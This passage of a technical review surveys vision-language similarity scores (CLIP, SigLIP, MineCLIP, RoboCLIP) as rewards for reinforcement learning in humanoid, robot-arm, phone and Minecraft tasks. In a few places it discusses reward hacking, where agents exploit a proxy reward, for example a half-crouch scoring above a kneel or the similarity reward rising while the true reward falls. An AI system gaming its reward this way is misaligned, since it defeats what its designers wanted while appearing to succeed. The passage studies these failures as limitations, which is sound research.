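Rocamonde and colleagues then rendered the same scene with realistic textures on the hill and the car. With both textures and regularization, the reward rose towards the summit, and at high regularization strengths its curve resembled the slope of the hill. Agents succeeded in 100% of test runs at most strengths. The physics and the goal had not changed, so the improvement came from the graphics. A reward that peaked in the right place had not been enough earlier, presumably because a car that starts in the valley learns from the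 rewards at nearby positions and can get stuck at a smaller peak on the way.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

The humanoid experiments used plain cosine similarity as the reward, without regularization. Each prompt began with "a humanoid robot". The table lists the rest of each prompt, what a human rater required for success, and how many of the final agent's runs succeeded.

| Task | Rest of the goal prompt | What the rater required | Success |
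|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and outwards, feet inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms raised | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor, legs stretched out sideways | 100% |
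| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | Standing, both hands on the hips and not on the chest | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | Only one foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Standing, arms crossed and not just hands touching | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues trained on each task with four random seeds and saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps. They kept the copy with the highest similarity reward and recorded 100 runs with it. One of the researchers watched every run and sorted it by whether the robot held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or all 100 steps. A run succeeded if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

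The 100% figures therefore measure the best copy of a policy, not how often training works. A task could score 100% even if training failed on three seeds and succeeded only on the fourth. But choosing the copy by its similarity reward required no human labels, so someone with no ground-truth reward could do the same. Rocamonde and colleagues call their rating method very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos of the agents so readers could judge for themselves.

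The soft actor-critic settings were tuned on kneeling and reused for the other seven poses. The three poses with poor results did not improve much with more tuning or new prompts. The agents did about as well with a regularization strength of 0.2 as with no regularization, and did worse at 0.4 and 0.6.

The simulated humanoid may have failed to stand on one leg for reasons unrelated to CLIP. Its feet are round, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that balancing on one is very hard or even impossible. They attribute the problems with crossed arms and hands on hips to the encoder, because both poses look much like ordinary standing.

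### Realistic graphics and a better camera

The standard MuJoCo humanoid also needed new graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues changed the colours of the robot and the background to look more realistic. They also replaced the camera, which moved with the robot and could make some poses impossible to judge, with a fixed one that looked slightly down at it. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of runs with the original scene, 91% with the new textures, and 100% with both the new textures and the new camera. They did not test the new camera with the old textures, so its effect alone could be larger than the nine points it added to the new textures.

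These results suggest a domain gap, which is a difference between the pictures an encoder was trained on and the pictures it has to score. CLIP's training pictures came from the web, where there are many photographs of people kneeling and few pictures of a plain figure in a physics simulator. A later experiment also suggests a domain gap. *GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the method of Rocamonde and colleagues to train a humanoid to bow, and people rated how well it completed the task from 0 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 with the original textures to 3.5 with improved ones, which is still low.

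The gap is wider when the picture is made of symbols. MiniGrid is a set of puzzles in which a small triangle moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested CLIP with goal-baseline regularization on several of them, using prompts that explained in brackets which shape was the agent and which was the goal. The agents made no progress on any of these puzzles. The flat graphics may not be the only cause, because the prompts also combined several achievements, such as opening a door and reaching a room, and the reward was a single score for all of them.

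### EPIC distance

Training an agent for every encoder and camera is expensive, and so is rating the results. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also compared rewards directly, using the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It measures how far apart two reward functions are, while ignoring some differences that cannot change which policy is best. For two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

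$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho\big(\mathcal{C}(R_1),\,\mathcal{C}(R_2)\big)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over some collection of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The function $\mathcal{C}$ puts each reward into a standard form:

$$\mathcal{C}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,a,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

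Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. A similarity reward depends only on the new state $s'$, so the two terms with $\gamma$ have the same average and cancel, leaving $R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S')]$, the reward minus its mean. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the calculation reduces to the ordinary correlation between the encoder's scores and human labels, which are 1 for frames that show the goal and 0 for all others.

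With labels of this kind, the correlation has a simple formula:

$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of goal frames, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the mean scores of goal frames and other frames, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose half the frames show kneeling, the means are 0.30 and 0.27, and $\sigma$ is 0.02. The correlation is 0.75 and the distance is 0.35. If only a tenth of the frames show kneeling, and the mean and spread of scores within each group stay the same, $\sigma$ falls to 0.016, the correlation falls to 0.56, and the distance rises to 0.47. The encoder is the same in both cases, so EPIC distances are comparable only when they come from the same frames.

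For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues collected frames from every saved policy of the training run with the highest reward under the largest encoder, and a researcher labelled each frame. Measured against these labels, regularization improved the reward for every encoder, especially the small ones. *VLP* (2025) makes a similar comparison for robot manipulation, measuring how well each reward correlates with the ground-truth reward. Its own reward model, which learns from preferences, correlated better than the method of Rocamonde and colleagues did with either no regularization or full regularization.

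A low EPIC distance does not guarantee a good agent. The labelled frames came from an agent trained with the largest encoder, so they show that agent's mistakes. A smaller encoder may give a high score to a strange pose that doesn't appear in those frames, and an agent training with that encoder could find the pose and keep it.

### Why only the largest encoder worked for kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four encoders on the kneeling task. RN50, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, uses a convolutional network for images. The other three, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, come from the open-source project OpenCLIP and were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. They use vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches, here 14 pixels wide. The letters after "ViT" give the model's size, from L (large) through H (huge) to bigG, the largest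 CLIP model publicly available at the time.

The EPIC distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. The trained agents' success rate instead jumped from 0% of runs with RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14 to 100% with ViT-bigG-14.

The jump may occur because EPIC distance averages over all the frames, while an agent looks for the highest score it can reach. Suppose an encoder gives an average of 0.30 to kneeling frames and 0.31 to a rare half-crouch. The correlation over thousands of frames can still be good, but the agent will learn the half-crouch. A slightly better encoder that gives the half-crouch 0.29 would have almost the same correlation and produce an agent that kneels. Rocamonde and colleagues note that EPIC distance improves predictably, but that the encoder size at which an agent will succeed is hard to predict.

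The comparison is strong evidence that the choice of encoder can decide whether a task succeeds, but weaker evidence that size alone is the reason. It covers only one pose, with two seeds per encoder. RN50 also differs from the others in architecture and training data, and larger models usually get more training compute. A size threshold for kneeling may not apply to other poses. Standing up might need less detail, and the crossed-arms pose failed even with ViT-bigG-14.

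The jump also affects later comparisons. *MVR* (2026), which proposes a reward from several video views, uses the method of Rocamonde and colleagues as a baseline, but with ViT-H-14, to match the size of its own video encoder, ViCLIP. This is a fair way to compare the methods at a given encoder size. But ViT-H-14 had already failed at kneeling in the original experiments, so a poor result for this baseline would be weak evidence about how the method performs with ViT-bigG-14.

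### Household and phone tasks

The humanoid agents each learned one pose. Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained agents to handle many goals, with one given in words at the start of each run. Their policies started from random weights and learned through Muesli, a DeepMind reinforcement learning algorithm, with the thresholded softmax as the only reward. The researchers recorded the ground-truth reward during training but withheld it from the agents, and they tested the agents on goals that had not occurred in training.

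One environment, Playhouse, is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. Its layout changes from run to run. In the easiest group of tasks, the agent must find an object and get as close to it as possible. In the next group it must also lift the object, and in the hardest it must place the object near another one.

The other environment, AndroidEnv, runs an emulated Android phone. The agent sees the screen and can tap, swipe and type. In one set of tasks, it must open one of ten common apps, such as Gmail, Chrome or the calculator. A larger set adds fifty less familiar apps. These goals presumably suit an encoder well, because opening an app changes the whole screen and a screenshot often contains the app's name. Phone screens also appear on the web with captions, so the domain gap may be small even though they don't look like photographs.

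In all these groups of tasks, the ground-truth reward rose with the similarity reward but stayed lower, so some of the similarity reward came from false positives, states in which the agent had not done the task. Baumli and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which the similarity reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, and did not see it within their training budget. It could still appear with longer training. Each episode also ended at the first reward of 1, which limited how much an agent could gain from a false positive.

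Larger encoders worked better here too. Baumli and colleagues used CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and first tested them on a fixed collection of Playhouse runs. They varied the threshold and plotted each encoder's precision (the share of rewarded frames in which the agent had really reached the goal) against its recall (the share of real successes that got a reward). Changing the threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. Larger encoders had better precision-recall curves, and agents trained with them earned more ground-truth reward on the test goals.

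The offline test therefore predicted which encoders would produce better agents, and performance did not jump abruptly as it had in the kneeling experiment. This may be because the results were averaged over many goals. Even if each goal has its own threshold, the average can rise gradually, because a slightly better encoder will pass the threshold for a few more goals.

The choice among the four prompt templates also mattered on the phone, and trying another sentence costs far less than a larger encoder does.

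### Small encoders with a library of human movements

An agent that controls every joint freely can reach a vast number of poses, and some may score well with the encoder without matching the text. *AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the range of poses by first training a low-level controller on 93 recordings of human movement, such as walking, dancing and kicking. (Jieming Cui, who also led *GROVE*, is not the Cui of *ZeST*.) A second network learned to distinguish the controller's movements from the recorded ones, and the controller earned reward when that network failed. After four days of training on one graphics processor, the controller could turn a code of 64 numbers into a short, natural-looking movement.

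For each new instruction, a high-level policy then learns which codes to choose, six times per second. Its reward is

$$r = \omega_c \cos(x, y) + \omega_s \exp\big(-4\,\|z-\hat z\|\big)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the embeddings of the frame and the instruction, $z$ is the chosen code, and $\hat z$ is a code drawn from those of the recorded movements. The second term keeps the policy close to movements that the controller has learned. The encoder was ViT-B/32, smaller than any of the vision transformers that Rocamonde and colleagues tried.

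In a test with five instructions, such as "raise two arms", 24 online workers rated AnySkill's success 6.2 out of 10 on average. AvatarCLIP and MotionCLIP, two earlier methods that also use CLIP to generate movement, scored 4.3 and 3.2. The result suggests that how large an encoder needs to be depends on how many strange poses the agent can reach, although the ratings are not comparable with success rates and the instructions differed from the eight poses.

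Cui and colleagues also tried other reward formulas in the same system. Their plain cosine scored 6.2 for success, a version that averaged image embeddings over several frames 5.1, and the regularized reward of Rocamonde and colleagues only 3.2. The last score is surprising because regularization had improved the EPIC distance most for small encoders. Regularization may explain the low score because it shrinks the differences between frames, as in the worked example earlier. If the weights stay the same, the term for familiar movements then counts for more relative to the instruction.

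Unlike Rocamonde and colleagues, they ended runs early. A run restarted whenever the head came within 15 centimetres of the floor, and with 80% probability after the similarity score had fallen eight times in a row. Without early stopping, the success rating dropped from 6.2 to 5.1. The head rule gives the agent information about the task that is missing from the sentence describing it, which Rocamonde and colleagues wanted to avoid. The rule helps with standing poses but would hinder an agent told to lie down.

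The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite each instruction, in fewer than eight words, as a description of one pose visible in a single frame. "Wave hi" became "raised arm bent at the elbow", and "take a bow" became "bow at a right angle". With the original wording, the success rating was only 3.1. Some tasks remained difficult because "do yoga" fits many poses, which leaves the agent without a single target, and "walk in a circle" takes a long time, while each frame shows only a person walking.

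Because the reward comes from a picture of the whole scene, the same system could also learn to kick a ball or open a door. For these tasks, the researchers aimed the camera at the object by hand. Success ratings were lower, at 5.4 for interacting with objects and 4.5 for interacting with the surrounding scene.

### Realistic images without rendering them during training

Rendering and encoding every frame takes most of the time in such a system. Cui and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 104 million states to predict CLIP's image embedding directly from the positions and speeds of the body. This made training about ten times faster. But because the network had learned from the simulator's plain images, its predictions had the same domain gap as those images.

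*GROVE*, from the same group, replaces it with Pose2CLIP. The researchers collected 1.7 million human poses and rendered each from five angles in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with realistic textures and lighting. They averaged the five CLIP embeddings for each pose and trained a two-layer network to predict the average from the joint angles. The slow rendering happens before the agent starts training, so the agent gets a reward based on realistic images with almost no computation per step.

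With the similarity score as the only reward, Pose2CLIP raised the task completion rating from 6.1 to 6.8 and cut training time from 59 to 16 minutes. Both versions used ViT-B/32. The improvement could come from the realistic images or from averaging over five views, since Cui and colleagues changed both at once. The rating for how natural the movements looked barely changed, from 5.94 to 5.95. Adding a reward program written by a language model raised the completion rating further, to 7.9.

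Pose2CLIP takes only the body's pose as input, so an object such as a ball or a door doesn't affect the reward unless the programmer adds it to the input and renders new training images with it.

### Newer encoders and the limits of size

Newer training methods have improved encoders of the same size, so the largest encoder of 2023 is no longer the obvious choice. SigLIP, a family of encoders from Google, learns to decide separately whether each image-text pair matches, instead of picking the right caption from a batch. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares base-size encoders with 16-pixel patches and images 224 pixels wide. OpenAI's CLIP classified 68.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on the categories, and SigLIP 2 classified 78.2%. CLIP found the right COCO picture for a caption 33.1% of the time, and SigLIP 2 found it 52.1% of the time.

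SigLIP 2's better score on COCO is promising because matching captions to pictures is close to what a similarity reward requires. But COCO pictures show very different scenes, while an encoder used for reward has to rank frames of one body in one room. The better score doesn't establish that SigLIP 2 can distinguish a kneel from a half-crouch.

*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares encoders as rewards, though for drawing rather than control. A language model writes code that produces a picture, and reinforcement learning trains it to match the picture more closely to a description. A separate test used questions about the finished pictures to check whether they showed what the description required. SigLIP led to better results than CLIP, but larger encoders within each family did not reliably help. The large SigLIP encoder did a few points worse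 than the base version, and CLIP ViT-L/14 did only marginally better than ViT-B/32.

This weakens the claim that a larger encoder always makes a better reward, but it doesn't contradict the kneeling result. ViT-L-14 also failed at kneeling, so a comparison of CLIP models up to that size would have missed the jump at ViT-bigG-14. Kneeling also requires an encoder to detect smaller differences than recognizing a drawing of the wrong object does, because a half-crouch differs from a kneel by the angle of the knees.

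An encoder's size also depends on both its image network and its text network. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) separates their effects by training all 30 combinations of five image networks, with 10 to 352 million parameters, and six text networks, with 3 to 145 million. It finds that a larger text network can lower zero-shot performance. The study measured CLIP's general performance, not its use as a reward, and all its models are much smaller than ViT-bigG-14. But Rocamonde and colleagues and Baumli and colleagues did not vary the two networks independently, so their comparisons do not show whether a larger text network helps.

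### Choosing the encoder, camera, textures and prompt

A programmer can test most of these choices on labelled frames before training an agent. The frames should include successes, ordinary states and near misses, such as a half-crouch when the goal is kneeling. For each combination of encoder, camera, textures and prompt, the programmer can measure how well the reward correlates with the labels, or plot a precision-recall curve if the reward will use a threshold. The programmer can also inspect the highest-scoring frames that do not show the goal, because an agent may learn to produce them. After a short training run, labelling some of the agent's frames and repeating the test would catch problems with poses missing from the first set.

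A sensible starting point is to compare the largest image network that fits the compute budget with a newer but smaller one, such as SigLIP 2. The text network adds little computation because it runs only once per prompt. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports about 5 milliseconds per frame for the small ViT-B/32, so the 10 million frames of one humanoid run take about 14 hours on one GPU. Captioning each frame with a generative model takes about 2 seconds, or more than seven months for the same run. In a small test, the direct CLIP score recognised 13 of 18 steps towards a goal and the best captioning method recognised 12, so captioning showed no advantage, although 18 steps are too few to rank the two.

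The camera should keep the body parts or objects that define the goal in view throughout the run. A fixed camera worked for a humanoid that stays in one place. AnySkill, whose agents move around, placed the camera three metres from the starting point and one metre above the ground, and turned it to follow the pelvis. Poses that look alike from the front, such as standing and leaning forward, may need a side view or an average over several views.

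If the policy takes joint positions as input instead of images, as AnySkill's does, the programmer can easily change the simulator's textures to make the scene look realistic for the encoder without changing what the agent observes. If the policy takes the same images as the encoder, new textures also change its input. On a real phone or robot, the programmer may not be able to change the appearance at all. In that case, the alternatives are a better encoder or fine-tuning.

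A prompt that describes the body's position, such as AnySkill's "left leg forward, right leg retreats", gives the encoder more to match than "kick". Comparing several wordings on the same labelled frames requires no training or further rendering.

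## Robot manipulation with pretrained encoders

A robot arm turning a stove knob changes very little of the image, whereas a humanoid that kneels changes its whole outline, which fills much of the image. CLIP's ViT-B/32 divides an image 224 pixels wide into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so a knob 20 pixels wide can fit inside one square, and the other 48 may look almost the same before and after the turn. Moving the camera closer enlarges the knob but can push the arm's approach out of view.

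The arm also blocks the camera's view. The gripper has to cover the knob to turn it, so the view is worst when the reward should change.

Success in manipulation also depends on contact, which is hard to see. In an image, a gripper closed around a mug looks nearly the same as one closed just in front of it, but only the first can lift the mug. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewards for robot arms, lists small changes in contact, grasp stability and force among the details that colour images may not reveal.

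A goal prompt about the object also gives little guidance before contact. The microwave looks equally closed whether the arm is a metre away or touching the handle, so a reward for "an open microwave" stays roughly flat until the door moves. The remaining variation comes mostly from the arm's appearance. Although the reward is dense, the agent has to find the handle by chance, much as it would with a sparse reward.

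### Goal images against goal sentences

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested whether their method, ZeST, identifies the frames in which a task is done. ZeST compares a change in the picture with a change in the goal. They ran expert policies with varying amounts of added noise in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with one robot arm, so that some runs succeeded and others failed. The goals were to turn two burner knobs and to open a microwave, a sliding door and two hinged doors.

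For each goal, they ranked all the recorded frames by similarity and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task done. The score was the cosine between the two changes. The goals could be pictures, such as a closed and an open microwave, or sentences. CLIP's results were:

| Form of the goal | Frames from one task | Frames from all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
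| Images from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0% |

Text succeeded 9.8% of the time, slightly less than the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random from one task. Most of its successes came from one hinged door, where text scored 46% and chance was about 5%. On four of the six goals, including both knobs and the microwave, random picks did better than text.

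In the microwave task, 92% of CLIP's top frames showed an open microwave when the goal was given as internet photographs, but only 1% did when it was given as text. The image encoder had therefore registered the difference between open and closed, but CLIP failed to link the words to that difference. One possible reason is that CLIP is trained to match a caption to the right picture among thousands of mostly unrelated ones, and mentioning a microwave is usually enough for that. Nothing in this training forces the direction from "closed" to "open" in the text embeddings to match the corresponding direction in the image embeddings.

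Getting a goal image from the same scene usually requires someone to do the task first, which defeats much of the purpose of using a robot. Internet photographs avoid this problem, but a single photograph gives a noisy score. Cui and colleagues, who had 50 goal examples per task, found that averaging over several generally helped.

CLIP was not always the best choice, even for images. A second test used frames from Something-Something V2, a collection of short handheld videos of everyday actions. The task was to find frames in which a person had opened a door, drawer, laptop or similar object. When the goals were other real videos and the test covered one kind of object at a time, CLIP's top frames were right 47% of the time, compared with about 90% for ResNet-50 and MoCo, two networks trained only on ImageNet pictures. Neither of those networks can take a sentence as its goal, so a programmer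 who wants to use language has to accept CLIP's weaker result or look for another encoder that accepts text.

The paper also used the score as a reward, but only on recorded data, so the learning algorithm could not try new actions in the kitchen. The algorithm, a decision transformer, predicts actions from past observations and a target return. With rewards from internet images, it achieved 90.8% of the expert's return, compared with 80.7% for copying the recorded actions. This is a real gain, but the recorded runs already averaged 81.2%, so the reward mainly had to favour the better parts of competent behaviour rather than help an untrained arm learn the tasks from scratch. The experiment used no text goals, and the 90.8% applies to goal images chosen for their high similarity.

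Even the image results have two restrictions. Occlusion disturbed the scores so much that the researchers often had to remove the arm from the view, which is easy in a simulator but takes extra image processing on a real robot. They also restrict the method to tasks with a striking visual change beyond a change of position, such as opening a door rather than moving a cup to the left. In a trial with videos of furniture assembly, similarity to the successive subgoals did not clearly show when each one was complete.

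### One score at the end of an episode

A video can show that a robot arm closed a drawer when a single frame can't, because the gripper may cover the drawer in that frame. The video may also show the drawer before and after, and the movement in between. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward on this idea. Despite the name, its main encoder is S3D, a video-text network trained on HowTo100M, a large set of short clips of people doing everyday tasks, with descriptions.

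The agent acts for 128 steps. The program then thins the recording to the 32 frames that S3D expects, encodes it as a vector $z^v$, and compares it with the vector $z^d$ of a sentence or a demonstration video:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ z^d\cdot z^v & t = T\end{cases}$$

The reward is an unnormalized dot product rather than a cosine similarity, so a video embedding with a larger norm can raise the reward without a better match. However, because the reward is given only once, the agent cannot collect it repeatedly by waiting in a pose that scores well.

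The agent gets only one reward for 128 actions and has to work out which of them mattered. The reward still varies between episodes, so a near miss can earn more than aimless movement, whereas an ordinary success reward would give both the same score. The policy had an easier task than the encoder because it received the simulator's exact state, while the reward was computed from images.

Sontakke and colleagues tested text descriptions on three tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The descriptions were "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" (for closing a door) and "robot pushing red button". They had first checked the encoder on ten videos per task. For each task, the score for the correct description correlated best with the true reward. The trained agents completed all three tasks without any other training reward. Their true returns were more than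 double those of GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations.

GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations and had only one each, which makes the comparison less one-sided than it looks, although their demonstrations included the exact simulator states. The choice of tasks matters more, because all three require only one push against a large, distinctly coloured part and no grasping. In two harder Metaworld tasks, pushing a coffee mug and opening a faucet, the similarity reward was not enough, and the arm sometimes approached the right object but did not complete the task. Fine-tuning these policies on one robot demonstration that included the actions turned the partial successes into complete ones.

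For Franka Kitchen, the researchers stopped using text because the simulator looked too different from S3D's training videos. The goal was instead one video of the robot doing the task in the same kitchen. Agents learned to move a kettle and open sliding and hinged cabinets, again with no other training reward. Since the text and kitchen tasks were in different simulators, the results don't measure how much a demonstration adds on a given task.

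A demonstration also shows how to move, so the agent earns reward for imitating the movement as well as for achieving the result. The video for the sliding cabinet showed a wide circular swing, and the agent learned a similar swing, missed the cabinet on the first pass and then corrected itself. The video for the hinged cabinet showed a twirl of the wrist, and the agent reproduced the twirl, missed the handle and pushed the door open near its hinge. Rewarding imitation is useful when the manner of the movement matters.

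The demonstration need not come from the same robot. Videos of an animated hand pressing a button or opening a drawer, and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge, served as goals for the matching Metaworld tasks. Agents trained on them did two to three times as well as GAIL and AIRL before any fine-tuning. The researchers also made a mixed goal by taking the embedding of a robot pressing a red button, subtracting the embedding of the words "red button", and adding the embedding of "green drawer". An agent trained to close the drawer with this goal did better than one trained with the sentence alone, which suggests that the video added information about the pushing movement.

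In the same system, agents performed very poorly when the reward was ordinary CLIP's measure of the match between a sentence and the last frame of the episode. Sontakke and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about motion. They may be right, but CLIP and S3D were also trained on different data, so the experiment does not isolate motion as the cause.

The arm's positive results on the easier tasks also depend on the true reward. The researchers trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the copy of the policy with the best ground-truth return. Rocamonde and colleagues, by contrast, had used the similarity reward itself to choose their humanoid policies. On a real robot with no ground-truth reward, a person would have to watch the policies and pick one, as Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge.

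### Many language rewards for practice

LAMP, the pretraining method of Adeniji and colleagues, depends less on the accuracy of the similarity reward. The agent later learns the actual task from a hand-written reward based on the simulator's true state, so an error in the similarity score only wastes some pretraining.

Practice takes place in a modified version of RLBench, a simulator for robot arms. Each episode places random objects on a table and usually covers the table, walls and floor with textures from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. A program draws an instruction about one of the objects, such as picking up a bag, and the policy receives the instruction along with the camera image. Its reward at each step is

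$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{language}}$$

The novelty term comes from Plan2Explore, which rewards the agent for reaching states where several learned models of the environment predict different outcomes. The language term is usually the score of R3M, the video-trained model described earlier. After 100,000 steps of practice, the researchers fix one instruction that roughly matches the new task and switch to the hand-written reward.

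Pretraining with LAMP consistently made later learning more efficient than starting from scratch on the RLBench tasks, which included picking up a cup, pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan. It did better than Plan2Explore alone on some tasks and roughly matched it on others. The researchers had fixed the gripper's orientation, so all the tasks were ones that could be done without rotating it. Each curve averages only three seeds.

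On Pick Up Cup, the researchers also replaced R3M with CLIP ViT-B/32 and the change-product formula. R3M gave consistently good results after fine-tuning, and CLIP also did reasonably well, even though R3M seems to have a large advantage from learning from video rather than single images. This experiment is a weak test of the two as rewards, because novelty normally has nine times the weight of language in the formula and the later reward corrects whatever the agent learned wrongly about cups. When the researchers pretrained with only one of the two terms, novelty and language performed about equally well, and the mixture did best.

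LAMP therefore provides no evidence that a similarity reward alone can teach an arm to pick up a cup. Adeniji and colleagues considered this unlikely because the scores fluctuated so much even during expert runs. Their result shows a less demanding use for such scores, which is to steer the agent toward objects that people talk about and handle.

### Similarity rewards as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

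RoboCLIP has since become a standard baseline. In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained agents with its reward and with several newer ones on four Metaworld tasks and five from LIBERO-10, a set of long household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Every agent learned from camera images for a million steps, with five seeds, and received the true success signal in addition to its dense reward. This setting is easier than the original one, where the similarity reward was the agent's only reward.

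On the short Metaworld tasks, several of the older and newer rewards eventually produced useful policies. On LIBERO-10, RoboCLIP struggled. Yang and colleagues suspect that matching whole runs breaks down when the agent moves at a different speed from the reference, pauses, or has to correct a mistake. They report RoboCLIP's results as learning curves. For five other methods, they also give success rates on LIBERO-10, averaged over four seeds:

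| Reward | How it works | Success on LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TemporalOT | Aligns the run with a demonstration, frame by frame | 22.6% |
| RoboDopamine | Vision-language model trained to score progress | 36.7% |
| GVL | Generative model that estimates progress from shuffled frames | 45.1% |
| Robometer | Vision-language model trained on comparisons between runs | 48.8% |
| RARM | Locates the run's progress along one demonstration | 95.6% |

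TemporalOT, the method in this table most similar to RoboCLIP, did worst. RARM is the researchers' own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It compares the last few frames with every part of one successful demonstration, and gives a reward of 1 when the best match is both confident and further along than any before. The researchers also tested the raw similarity as the reward, and the agent did worse. That result is informative about similarity rewards in general, because the encoder stayed the same and only the formula changed. RARM's formula resembles DECKARD's rule about new maxima, but it tracks the furthest progress through the task instead of the highest score.

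RARM avoids the weakness that Cui and colleagues found in 2022 partly by having no text encoder, but it needs a demonstration of every task. Newer rewards that take a sentence still misidentify what it refers to. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired videos of a robot moving one object with an instruction to move another object on the same table. Robometer's progress estimate rose during about 76% of the running time of these videos, although the robot never approached the named object. With the correct instruction, the same model ordered the frames almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.983 between progress and time. Hu, Lu and colleagues' own system uses a generative model with 27 billion parameters that inspects the recording and checks its own account of events. It reduced the 76% for the mismatched videos to about 8%.

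Neither paper reports scores for image-based CLIP. The closest recent evidence is the comparison in *VLP*, described earlier, which was unfavourable to CLIP.

### Milliseconds per frame against accuracy

CLIP still has the advantage of speed, taking a few milliseconds per frame compared with about 2 seconds for the generative model in the *Reward-Zero* comparison.

*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models by asking them at every decision step whether each subgoal of a task was complete, using 50 recorded runs per task. In a task where an arm sorts cubes by colour, the open model Qwen2-VL-72B judged 69% of the subgoals correctly and took 36 seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and less accurate, taking 173 seconds and judging 55% correctly. If these times are per run and the 872 queries cover all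 50 runs, as seems likely from the figures, a query took about 2 seconds with Qwen and 10 with Claude. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well judge better.

Total scoring time also depends on how often the reward is computed. RoboCLIP computes one score per 128 steps, or fewer than 8,000 in a million steps, so even a model that takes 2 seconds per score could finish in a little over four hours. On this schedule, the agent gets only one reward per episode. LAMP and RoboCLIP both collect a complete episode before scoring it, so a slow encoder delays learning but doesn't slow the arm's movements. There is less time for scoring when a real robot must receive rewards as it moves. RARM's real-robot experiments computed about five rewards per second, which allows about 200 milliseconds for each.

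Zhao and colleagues gained more from changing what the large model does. Their method queries it only at the start of a run, to list the subgoals, judge which are already complete, and write code describing where each object should end up. A smaller vision model then tracks the objects, and a statistical filter updates the estimate of which subgoals are complete. With Qwen2-VL-72B on the cube-sorting task, accuracy rose from 69% to 95%, but the time fell only from 36 to 31 seconds because tracking also takes time. The method suits tasks in which object positions define success, the tasks that Cui and colleagues had ruled out for ZeST.

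## Fine-tuning on game video: MineCLIP and its successors in Minecraft

Most of the encoders in the robot experiments were trained on images and videos that looked little like the simulator. Much better training data is available for Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and fight monsters, because players upload huge amounts of footage to YouTube and often explain aloud what they are doing. An encoder fine-tuned on these videos learns from the same cows, tools and landscapes that an agent will encounter in the game. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained such an encoder, MineCLIP, and used its score as a reward on twelve tasks.

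### Training on narrated videos

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 videos with English transcripts, about 33 years of footage. A program searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and extended each match into a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (CLIP's text encoder accepts no more than 77). It then picked a random moment during the passage and cut a clip of up to 16 seconds around it. This gave 640,000 clip-passage pairs.

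MineCLIP starts from OpenAI's CLIP and uses the same contrastive loss, with video clips in place of images. The image encoder, a ViT-B/16, computes an embedding for each of 16 frames spread evenly over the clip. Fan and colleagues built two versions, which differ in how they combine the 16 embeddings into one. The averaging version takes their mean, which discards their order, so walking up to a cow looks the same as backing away from it. The attention version passes them through two transformer layers that can use the order. Two small adapter layers then adjust the result. Within CLIP's own image and text networks, training changes only the last two layers, so the model keeps most of what CLIP learned from the web.

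While the agent plays, the program scores its latest 16 frames against the goal prompt. Klissarov and colleagues describe this reward as non-Markovian, meaning it depends on past observations as well as the present one, so two identical screens can receive different rewards. The agent's 16 frames may also cover much less time than a training clip. Frames in a training clip are up to a second apart, while the agent's frames are consecutive and Minecraft normally runs at 20 steps a second.

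### Training an agent with the score

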